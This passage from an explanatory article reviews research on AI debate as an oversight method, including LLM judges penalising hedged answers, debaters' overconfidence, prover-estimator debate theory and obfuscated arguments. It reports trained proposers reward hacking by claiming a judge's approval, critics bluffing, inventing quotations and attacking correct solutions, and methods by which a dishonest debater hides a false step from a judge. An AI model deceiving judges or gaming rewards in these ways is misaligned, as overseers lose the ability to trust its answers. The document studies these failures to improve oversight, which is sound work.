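Punishing apparent lies sometimes led judges to the wrong verdict. In some debates, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the honest one had lied, and in others the honest debater had misread the story. In at least one, the debater with the correct answer lied deliberately, thinking it would help. Michael and colleagues expect punishing lies to become more useful as debaters improve, because better debaters should make fewer honest mistakes. But a skilled debater that changes its answer because the question is hard could still be punished.

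Judges may also grow suspicious of a speaker who argues well for the other side. When GPT-4 acted as the single expert, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges may have caught it lying clumsily, or got it to make a compelling case for the opposite answer. Arguing well for the other side was a sensible clue in that experiment, because the researchers had told GPT-4 which answer to defend. But an honest debater that is unsure might also give good arguments for both answers, and a judge who relied on the same clue would mistake its honesty for a sign that it was defending the wrong one.

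Michael and colleagues did not vary how much the debaters hedged or whether they changed their minds. Their debaters had little reason to do either, because they had read the story, had to defend an assigned answer and scored points according to how much probability the judge gave that answer. Researchers could test this directly by showing judges several versions of the same debate, in which the honest debater states a claim flatly, gives it a probability, or states it flatly and later withdraws it.

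## What do AI judges reward, and what do trained debaters learn?

Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can give. In one 2026 experiment, researchers ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps took about 51,000 verdicts, all from another language model. How training affects honest uncertainty therefore depends largely on what AI judges reward.

### How AI judges treat hedged answers

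*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five judges, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. In one task, the judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate was correct. Each candidate came in a plain version, a version with a phrase such as "very confidently", and a version with a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The added phrases did not affect whether the answer was correct, so a reliable judge would have given all three versions the same verdict.

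The table shows how often the two Llama judges accepted answers from GPT-4, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

| Judge and type of answer | Plain | Sounds certain | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, correct answers | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, wrong answers | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, correct answers | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, wrong answers | 32.1% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

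The smaller judge rejected more than half of the correct answers when they sounded unsure, even though it could compare them with the reference answer. The larger judge was much less affected. Most of the five judges marked answers down for both kinds of phrase, but more heavily for expressions of doubt, and the larger models were less sensitive to them. Human judges in the same study based their judgments on whether the answer was correct.

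Suppose a debater earned one point each time the smaller judge accepted its answer. Hedging would lower its average score by about 0.47 points on correct answers and 0.40 on wrong ones, so it would do better to stop hedging either way. With the larger judge, the drops would be only 0.03 and 0.08 points, respectively. Plain answers did best with both judges, so training might teach a debater to leave out any mention of its confidence rather than to boast.

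A judge without a reference answer should trust a calibrated debater's hedged answers less, because they are wrong more often than the ones it states firmly. The experiment removed this link between hedging and error by adding the same kinds of phrase to right and wrong answers. Its judges are also old by 2026 standards, and the larger Llama model's results suggest that the problem may shrink as judges improve.

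### Confidence that the judge cannot see

A debater's wording may not reflect how confident it is. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at token probabilities, the probabilities a language model gives to each word or piece of a word it writes. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini discussed what scores student essays deserved. One argued for a range of scores, and the other challenged the first copy's reading of the essay. GPT-5-mini then graded how well each had followed its instructions, justified its claims and used evidence.

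Higher token probabilities were only weakly associated with better grades. The average correlation was 0.335 for the copy that argued for a score and 0.177 for the challenger, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures overstate the relationship, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlations.

The probabilities were better at revealing critical failures, such as invented evidence or major self-contradictions. Given one response with a critical failure and one without, they would rank the two correctly about 80% of the time for the copy that argued for a score and 63% of the time for the challenger, compared with 50% by chance. The challenger also had lower token probabilities throughout the middle of its responses, perhaps because there are more ways to criticise an argument than to continue it.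 A judge that treated low token probabilities as a sign of lying would therefore suspect critics partly because of their role.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how sure a model is that a claim is true. GPT-5-mini also did not see these probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether AI judges reward confident wording. But the grading rules included a consistency check that gave zero to any response with a major internal contradiction, however good the rest was. An honest debater that corrected itself partway through a response would score zero if the judge mistook the correction for a major contradiction.

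Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After its opening speech, rebuttal and closing speech, each debater privately stated its confidence that it would win as a bet between 0 and 100.

Only one side can win, so calibrated debaters' bets on their own chances of winning should average 50%. The actual bets averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches, 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. One debater may have good reason to grow more confident during a debate, but its opponent should then grow less confident, so rational updating cannot explain an average rise across both sides.

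Prasad and Nguyen also ran debates between copies of the same model.

| Type of debate | Average opening bet | Average closing bet | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies that could see each other's bets | 63.5 | 74.2 | 33.3% |
| Copies told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 | 0% |

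Telling the copies the correct odds fixed their average opening bet but did not stop their confidence from rising. In another version, Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to think through why their opponent might win, and the average bet rose only from 67.0 to 70.1. This suggests that debaters were overconfident partly because they did not think enough about the other side's case, and that instructions can reduce the problem.

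The debaters were betting on whether they would win, and a debater can expect to win with a claim it doubts or lose with one it is sure of. The experiment cannot show how well calibrated each debater was, because the policy questions had no agreed answers and the AI jury that Prasad and Nguyen used to pick winners gave inconsistent verdicts.

Prasad and Nguyen found that models can be overconfident in debates before any debate training, using generally available models and giving them no rewards. If debate rules required such models to state probabilities, an honest debater might report confidence that was already too high. The stated number may also differ from the debater's reasoning. When copies of one model gave a numerical estimate in their private reasoning, their stated bet did not match it 17.6% of the time, or 20.4% if the opponent could see the bet.

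### Arguing for and against a belief

An honest debater defends what it believes, and this may help it win. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which any model changed its answer, leaving 145.

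The models argued both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the side they believed. But when GPT-5-chat compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it tended to prefer those for the side the model didn't believe. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest one possible explanation. Lying takes people more effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. The researchers are unsure whether this applies to AI systems. If it does, training that rewards the quality of each argument could favour debaters that argue against their beliefs, even if training that rewards winning does not.

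The advantage in winning may also have little to do with honesty. When both debaters spoke at the same time, the judge favoured the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, even though different models took turns defending it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's own opinions played a substantial role. If the judge and the debaters have similar opinions, a debater that argues for its own belief is often also arguing for what the judge already believes.

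When Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model, the model often chose to argue the judge's side instead of defending its own belief. The results are also weak evidence about debaters that are unsure, because the researchers removed the questions on which a model's answer changed with the wording.

### Google DeepMind's training experiment

None of these experiments trained models to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

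Each debate had four steps.

1. The proposer, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasons in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges eight separate times whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

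The judge did not learn during training, and neither the judge nor the debaters received the correct answers, which Kenton and colleagues used only to measure results. For comparison, they trained one version of the proposer on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another on the correct answers.

On problems it had not trained on, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge. The gain was only about two percentage points, but accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, while without a critic it fell even as the judge's rewards kept rising. That stability matters in practice because people who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

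Without a critic, the proposer learned to sound certain. It used authoritative language and wrote comments as if the judge or an opponent had already approved its solution. Within the first 30% of training, this impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Kenton and colleagues give an example about a secretary who receives nine letters in order and always types the one on top of the pile. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for the afternoon's typing. The proposer answered 2⁷ = 128, reasoning that each of the first seven letters might or might not remain. It assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon, but the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain,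 there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up for every possible set of remaining letters gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer repeatedly declared that it was right, and the judge accepted 128.

When the proposer trained with a critic, these hacking habits did not appear late in training, although the proposer still took shortcuts and sometimes called a problem flawed. But the critic developed bad habits. It often conceded that a solution was correct early in training, but rarely did by the end. Some of its critiques identified steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, while others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Kenton and colleagues had told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to make the strongest case against every solution, but training led to the same behaviour in both.

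Two of their sample critiques show that a trained critic's certainty can be of little use to the judge. In one, the critic noticed that the proposer's answer relied on a value that three positive numbers could not produce. In the other, it invented an objection to a correct solution. Both times it claimed to have found "the single, outcome-changing error", echoing its instructions. The judge reached the right verdict in both cases by working through the mathematics.

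Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic's visible output to 150 words, although its private reasoning could be longer. In early trials without the limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The limit may also leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error or how sure it is.

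Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and restricting it to fewer than 50 words. Critics responded by bluffing more, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the proposer could reply to the critique, accuracy rose almost to what it had been with the stronger judge, but the proposer's replies became emphatic and accusatory.

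In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant supporting or attacking the solution, but the critic improved only slowly. Another version that only had to classify solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, so the critic's main difficulty seems to have been convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic, for the critic to learn from.

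### Critics that agreed and then attacked

In July 2026, another team published a progress report on a similar experiment. The team trained the model Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both proposer and critic on harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word.

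The proposer's accuracy rose in every version of the training. With a weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate produced higher accuracy than training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, but lower than training on the correct answers. When the judge was the same Qwen model as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, which left less room for improvement than in their experiment.

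The judge's verdicts became less reliable even as the solutions improved. In the longer debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the correct answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly and to repeat that it was inadequate, often without identifying a real flaw. In some debates the critic agreed that the solution appeared correct, then condemned it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly.

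The team attributed this to two features of the rules and has suggested changing both. The critic gained whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it spoke last. Carro and colleagues found a similar advantage when debaters spoke in turn, with the judge significantly favouring the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

The July results are preliminary. The published charts came from a single run of each version, and the team had spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for training without a critic. But both teams, using different models and judges, found that critics learned to make unfounded attacks.

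### What made false certainty pay

Consistency pressure did not cause this behaviour, since neither experiment used cross-examination or deducted points for contradictions. In Google DeepMind's main experiment, the critic spoke only once, so it had no earlier statement to contradict. In the July experiment, critics openly contradicted themselves and the judge still sided with them.

The rewards provide a simpler explanation. Suppose a solution would receive seven of the judge's eight votes if the critic conceded and six if the critic attacked it. The critic would earn 0.125 by conceding and 0.25 by attacking. This is true whether or not the solution is correct and no matter how sure the critic is. A critic that said "I found no flaw, but I am only 60% sure" would gain nothing from its honesty unless the statement reduced the proposer's votes. Scoring the critic on its stated probability would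 change this incentive if the judge had a reliable way to learn the correct answer.

Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and warned it that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions, but critics still learned to write emphatically.

Penalising contradictions would have discouraged the July critics from agreeing with a solution and then condemning it. But a critic that condemned the solution from the start would have avoided the penalty, so training might have taught critics never to agree. The rule would also have penalised an honest critic that found no flaw at first and then discovered a real one.

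Kenton and colleagues' rules discouraged changes of mind in a different way. In the debates where the proposer could reply, they told it to argue as hard as it could against the critique, and told the judge to consider only whether the proposer's original answer was correct. If the proposer admitted a mistake, the judge would be more likely to reach the right verdict, but the proposer would probably lose the reward. A proposer trained in this way has a reason to defend its first answer even if nobody checks it for consistency.

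### Whether the proposer stays calibrated

Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that the critic's honesty matters little, because developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. In their view, the critic may even lie, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers. They still consider the critics' superficial attempts to sway the judge a serious limitation, since a critic that wins this way may not be looking for real mistakes.

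This defence is weaker if what the model learns as critic carries over to its answers as proposer. The same model plays both roles with different instructions, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that learning one role may interfere with learning the other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves worry that a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in supervision could become more willing to behave badly in general. That could apply to a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic that then answers users as a proposer. Training two separate models would reduce the risk but take twice as much memory.

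Even if none of the critic's habits spread, the proposer's first answer could be badly calibrated. Kenton and colleagues measured its accuracy, its rewards and how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. The July team measured similar things and left honesty for later work because it is harder to define. None of these measures compares the proposer's stated confidence with how often it is right.

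The Google DeepMind proposer had little reason to state its confidence. Its instructions said that every problem was solvable and asked for a final answer that would convince the judge. At its peak accuracy with debate, about 25% of its answers were wrong. If it had presented every answer as certain, its confidence would have been about 25 percentage points too high on average. Damani and colleagues' experiments suggest that training for accuracy alone would not correct such overconfidence.

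The proposer's behaviour is some indirect evidence that a critic can help. Without a critic, the proposer learned to use authoritative language and to claim approval it had not received, but it largely avoided these habits when there was a critic. However, a proposer can stop making such claims and still present an answer as settled when it is only 60% sure.

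## What can an honest debater say when it knows an argument is wrong but not where?

A critic that cannot find a flaw may invent one, as the critics in Google DeepMind's experiment did. But a debater can have good reason to believe that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. It can then honestly say only that there is a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could often put their opponents in this position with obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for false conclusions in which only a few steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones.

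### A number that nobody has factored

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly factored it, but quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

Suppose two debaters are asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, because a primality test says so, and defends the test with two claims:

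1. A certain lemma (an intermediate mathematical result) is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it reports that a number is not prime.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no such factors. It picks a number X and also makes two claims:

1. There is no such factor smaller than X.
2. There is no such factor larger than X.

The dishonest debater chooses X so that both claims seem about equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If it could always tell whether RSA-2048 had a prime factor below X, it could keep halving the range and find the smaller prime after about 1,000 correct answers. But factoring RSA-2048 is far too hard for either debater.

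An honest debater that can't find the flaw can say only that one of the two claims must be wrong, because its own argument is sound. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's argument. If the debaters keep breaking the arguments into smaller steps, the debate over each argument ends at a small statement that one debater calls true and the other calls very probably true. All the steps the judge checks in the honest argument are true, and so are almost all of those in the dishonest one.

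If the dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. The other 90% of the time, the judge sees 100 true steps, just as in a sound proof. A judge who can check nearly all the steps has little need for a debate, because the debaters could write out their whole arguments.

The judge has no good rule for this case. If "there is a mistake somewhere" counts as a refutation, a liar can use it to defeat any long proof, but requiring the critic to point to the mistake lets a liar win with an obfuscated argument.

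Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to defeat debate, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in its proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. Failing to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is sound, even though failing to find a factor would be little evidence that none exists.

Arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including the one about the iceberg. One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might be unable to justify its suspicion. An expert who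 has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach is needlessly messy without being able to explain why to a layperson.

The same reader noticed that the honest debater had doubted every part of the argument about a ball on a string equally. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same. The debater's probabilities were honest, but they didn't help the judge find the error.

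### How each layer hides the mistake

Barnes and Christiano also use formal logic to show how a liar can make a mistake harder to find. Suppose the liar wants to defend a false statement, F. It picks another statement, A, which has a 50% chance of being true and which neither debater can settle. It then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. (In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false.) Each claim therefore has a 50% chance of being false.

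The liar can then split each claim in two, using two more statements, B and C, which also have a 50% chance of being true. With "⇒" standing for "if … then", the liar now makes four claims:

- Claim 1: B ⇒ A
- Claim 2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Claim 3: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Claim 4: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The first two together imply that A is true, and the last two together imply that if A is true, F is true. Again, exactly one of the four is false.

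| If A is | and | the only false claim is | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | Claim 1 | 25% |
| False | B is false | Claim 2 | 25% |
| True | C is true | Claim 3 | 25% |
| True | C is false | Claim 4 | 25% |

The liar can repeat this any number of times. Each layer doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is ever false. After ten layers there are 1,024 claims, each with about a one in a thousand chance of being the false one. After 20 layers, the chance for each claim is about one in a million.

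A calibrated opponent would have to say that each of the 1,024 claims is about 99.9% likely to be true, even though it is certain the whole argument is wrong. Both statements are correct. But if the debate narrows to a single claim, the two debaters disagree about its probability by only 0.1 percentage points, and the liar's claim will nearly always be true.

A liar can do something similar in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano suggest choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater would say. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends the subclaim with another one chosen the same way. After many rounds, the liar either is defending something true or has assumed enough falsehoods to defend almost anything.

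Barnes and Christiano had no solution. They concluded that judges might be able to trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a mistake or robust enough to survive several mistakes.

### Letting the critic answer with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which the critic does not have to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into parts. The critic, called the estimator, only gives the probability that each part is correct. The prover then has to show that those probabilities are wrong. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the paper's main theorem.

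1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question.
2. The estimator states the probability that the correct answer is "yes". A computer draws "yes" or "no" at random with that probability, and the prover gets a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
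4. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The computer draws one of these combinations at random and works out whether the original claim would be true in that case, scoring 1 if so and 0 if not. It subtracts the estimator's earlier probability from this score. The prover gains the difference if it said "too low", loses it if it said "too high", and gets nothing if it said "about right".
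6. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next, and steps 3 to 5 repeat.
7. After a fixed number of rounds, the prover says whether the estimator's last probability is too high or too low. A human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the rules calculate the payoff in the same way from the judge's answer.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ (rho), each round.

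The estimator gives each claim a probability, and the prover can in effect bet that it is too high or too low. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true and the estimator gives 60%, a prover that bets the estimate is too low will gain 0.2 times the stake on average. The estimator loses least on average by giving 80%. A proper scoring rule would create a similar incentive by comparing the estimator's probability directly with the truth.

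An estimator can therefore say "exactly one of these four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one". The rules require it to give probabilities for combinations of claims because a separate 75% for each claim would not show how the claims depend on one another.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities by sampling a model's answer several times or by using its token probabilities. In cross-examination, an opponent could use differences between the sampled answers as evidence of dishonesty, but this method uses them only to estimate a probability.

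The estimator's probability can also change after it sees the subclaims. If its first estimate was 70% and its new probabilities imply 50%, the prover gains only if it had already claimed that 70% was too high. A prover that cannot predict which way the estimate will move gains nothing on average.

The rules still check the prover for consistency. In the last round, a copy of the prover that has not seen the rest of the debate must supply the evidence the judge checks, so the prover cannot tailor its evidence to how the debate has gone.

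### An example with four claims

Suppose the prover claims that a program cannot crash. It splits this into four claims, each that a different quarter of the routes through the program is safe. All four must be true for the original claim to hold. The estimator has seen the program crash, but does not know which quarter contains the fault.

To keep the example short, suppose the prover splits its claim only once and ρ is 4. The starting reward is then 1/16, the stake after the split is 1/4, and the stake when the judge decides is 1.

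The estimator gives a 0% chance that the program cannot crash. The computer's random draw matches this estimate, so the prover gets no starting reward. The estimator then reports that exactly one of the four claims is false, with each equally likely to be the one. This is consistent with its earlier 0%, so the prover gains nothing from this round either.

The prover must now choose one of the four claims for the judge to check, and say whether the estimator's 75% is too high or too low.

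| What is true | What the prover says about 75% | Prover's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter is faulty, and the prover does not know which | Too low | Gains 0.25 three times in four, loses 0.75 otherwise | 0 |
| One quarter is faulty, and the prover does not know which | Too high | Loses 0.25 three times in four, gains 0.75 otherwise | 0 |
| All four quarters are safe, and the prover knows it | Too low | Always gains 0.25 | 0.25 |

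If an argument contains a mistake, the estimator can therefore say that there is one somewhere and lose nothing on average. If the argument is sound, the estimator loses 0.25 by saying this, but would lose only the starting reward of 1/16, or 0.0625, by admitting that the program could not crash.

The prover also does better by being honest. It would have received 0.0625 if it had admitted that the program could crash and the estimator had agreed, but it received an average of 0 by claiming that the program was safe.

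In a single debate, the judge may be unable to tell who is right. When one quarter is faulty, the judge finds the chosen claim true 75% of the time, as it would if the program were safe. The difference appears only in the average payoff over many debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern these averages and do not show that a judge can reach the right verdict on every question. The method is therefore better suited to training debaters than to helping one person settle one question.

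The example also assumes that the prover knows no more about the fault than the estimator. If the prover could tell that the first quarter was safe, it could choose that claim, say that 75% was too low and gain 0.25, even though its original answer was false. The estimator could prevent this only by also recognising that the quarter was safe and raising its estimate.

Under Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) blog post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters can draw on the same heuristics, as two copies of one model could. If the prover is a stronger model, or a very different one, the result no longer holds.

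### What the theorem promises

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. Soundness means false claims do not win, and completeness means true claims can win. Both are necessary, because a judge who rejected every claim would never accept a false one but would never accept a true one either.

Completeness depends on an assumption called stability. Suppose the estimator's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance of then getting the original claim wrong is at most ρ times ε. This must be true for every ε, however the errors are related, and at every point the debate might reach.

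For example, if a claim depends on three true subclaims and needs all of them, one error overturns it, so ρ is 3. If it needs only two, overturning it takes at least two errors, so ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. For this claim ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are, but for an argument that needs all 300 of its steps, ρ is 300.

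The main theorem covers debates in which the prover splits its claims d times.

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on at least a proportion 1 − γ of questions, a prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim. Suppose also that its argument is ρ-stable on at least a proportion 1 − γ of questions, where γ is less than one half. Then there is a strategy for the prover that, on at least a proportion 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. This is true against any estimator, however powerful.
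- **Soundness.** For any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here a is the proportion of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that can be as small as one likes. A smaller margin requires more computing by the estimator.

Soundness does not require stability. Even if a prover uses the most delicate and obfuscated argument it can find, a good enough estimator will stop it from gaining from a false answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

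Completeness requires stability because the estimator could otherwise hide a large error by spreading it over many subclaims. With stability, suppose ρ is 1.5 and the estimator is wrong about the original claim by 60 percentage points. To keep its answers consistent, it must be wrong about at least one subclaim by 40 points or more, and about one at the next level by about 27. The prover can follow the largest error down to the judge. The error may shrink at each level, but the stakes rise by the same factor, so the estimator gains nothing by delaying its admission of the error.

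If the argument instead has 1,000 steps that must all be true, the estimator can label the whole argument false while assigning each step a 99.9% chance of being true. If the rules in the earlier example applied to this argument, with ρ still set to 4, an honest prover would earn only 0.001 from the judge's decision, much less than the 0.0625 that the theorem guarantees for stable arguments.

The theorem would cover this argument if ρ were set to 1,000, but the guaranteed payoff would then be only one in a million. A payoff that small would be hard for a learning algorithm to detect among the random gains and losses of individual debates.

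For stable arguments, the improvement over older forms of debate can be large. If the prover splits each claim into three, ten times over, the lowest level has 59,049 claims. A critic that chose what to attack at random would find a single mistake about once in 59,000 debates. If ρ is 1.5, prover-estimator debate should give a useful training signal after a number of debates on the order of 58.

A second theorem describes what successful training should achieve. It applies when the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then responds almost as well as it can. If the prover has also come close to maximising its payoff, it answers more than a proportion 1 − 5δ of questions correctly, where δ is a small number chosen in advance. For δ = 1%, that means more than 95% of questions.

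The conditions for this result are demanding. The prover's argument can be unstable on at most a proportion δ/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and can contain subclaims the prover cannot answer on at most the same proportion. With ten splits (d = 10), ρ = 1.5 and δ = 1%, each limit is about one question in 8,650.

The estimator may also need an enormous amount of computing. The theorem's upper limit on the number of steps is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η², where q is the number of subclaims in each split and n is the length of the question. With three subclaims per split and the same figures as before, this is more than 10 trillion steps per unit of length, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A trained model might need far fewer.

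Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator exists, but their proof does not provide a way to train one, either. It builds the estimator by starting with equal probabilities for every combination and repeatedly correcting any error that the prover could exploit. Each correction requires the true answers, so nobody could use this procedure on questions people cannot already answer.

### Honest arguments that still lose

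In prover-estimator debate, an honest critic no longer has to find the mistake, but an honest prover has a harder task. Even if it already has a correct argument, it must find one that can survive doubts about its individual steps.

Many mathematical proofs do not meet this requirement, because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for less precise claims. Scientific and legal arguments may be more suitable, since they often rest on many pieces of evidence. For a computer program, the prover could provide enough tests that the argument for the program holds even if some tests are poor.

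A prover can also make an argument more stable by collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. But the rules include no check that the evidence is independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty data could all be wrong, and the vote would then make a false claim look well supported. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that independence matters for safety if debaters use this technique, and that people would have to establish it by other means.

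A true answer can also fail because the prover cannot explain it. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, but a prover may be sure of its answer and unsure of every argument for it, as the debaters were with the slinky in 2019.

In comments on the blog post, Barnes praised the technical work but said it should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She later added that she did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. Her original problem was how to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look similar. A judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore some honest ones too.

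In the RSA-2048 example, a dishonest prover gains nothing under the new rules by claiming that the number has no factors, because the estimator can say that a factor exists and spread its doubt over the possible ranges. But an honest prover with a long proof that its primality test works still has a problem, because if the proof needs every step, the estimator can spread a little doubt over each one with very little penalty.

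Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and said the AISI team hoped to run more debates with human participants and build question sets designed to reveal obfuscated arguments. He thought later experiments on debate and similar methods had been too small in various ways to detect the problem. The blog post also says that the paper does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments.

Barnes saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in the 2019 experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Second, researchers might find rules for telling when debaters would know where to look for a mistake in an argument.

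Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that the human judge may be biased. Suppose people tend to think unpleasant claims are false. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it can steer the debate towards a claim the judge will get wrong. The estimator could try to predict the judge's answers instead of the truth, but a biased judge's answers may contradict one another. The prover could then catch the estimator either disagreeing with the judge or being inconsistent. Irving accepted that systematic bias was a big problem, and said other protocols might withstand some kinds of it.

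Stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily changes to the inputs of a yes-or-no calculation can change its result. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) uses this measure to study a new debate protocol.

### A trial with small language models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with a claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover broke this claim into subclaims, the estimator gave a probability for each, and the prover chose one to pursue. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge. They checked the final claim several times, and the debate used the majority verdict.

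The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about 1 billion parameters. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round, using the Brier score to compare its probabilities with the AI judges' verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding subclaims on which the estimator was badly calibrated and for breaking down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

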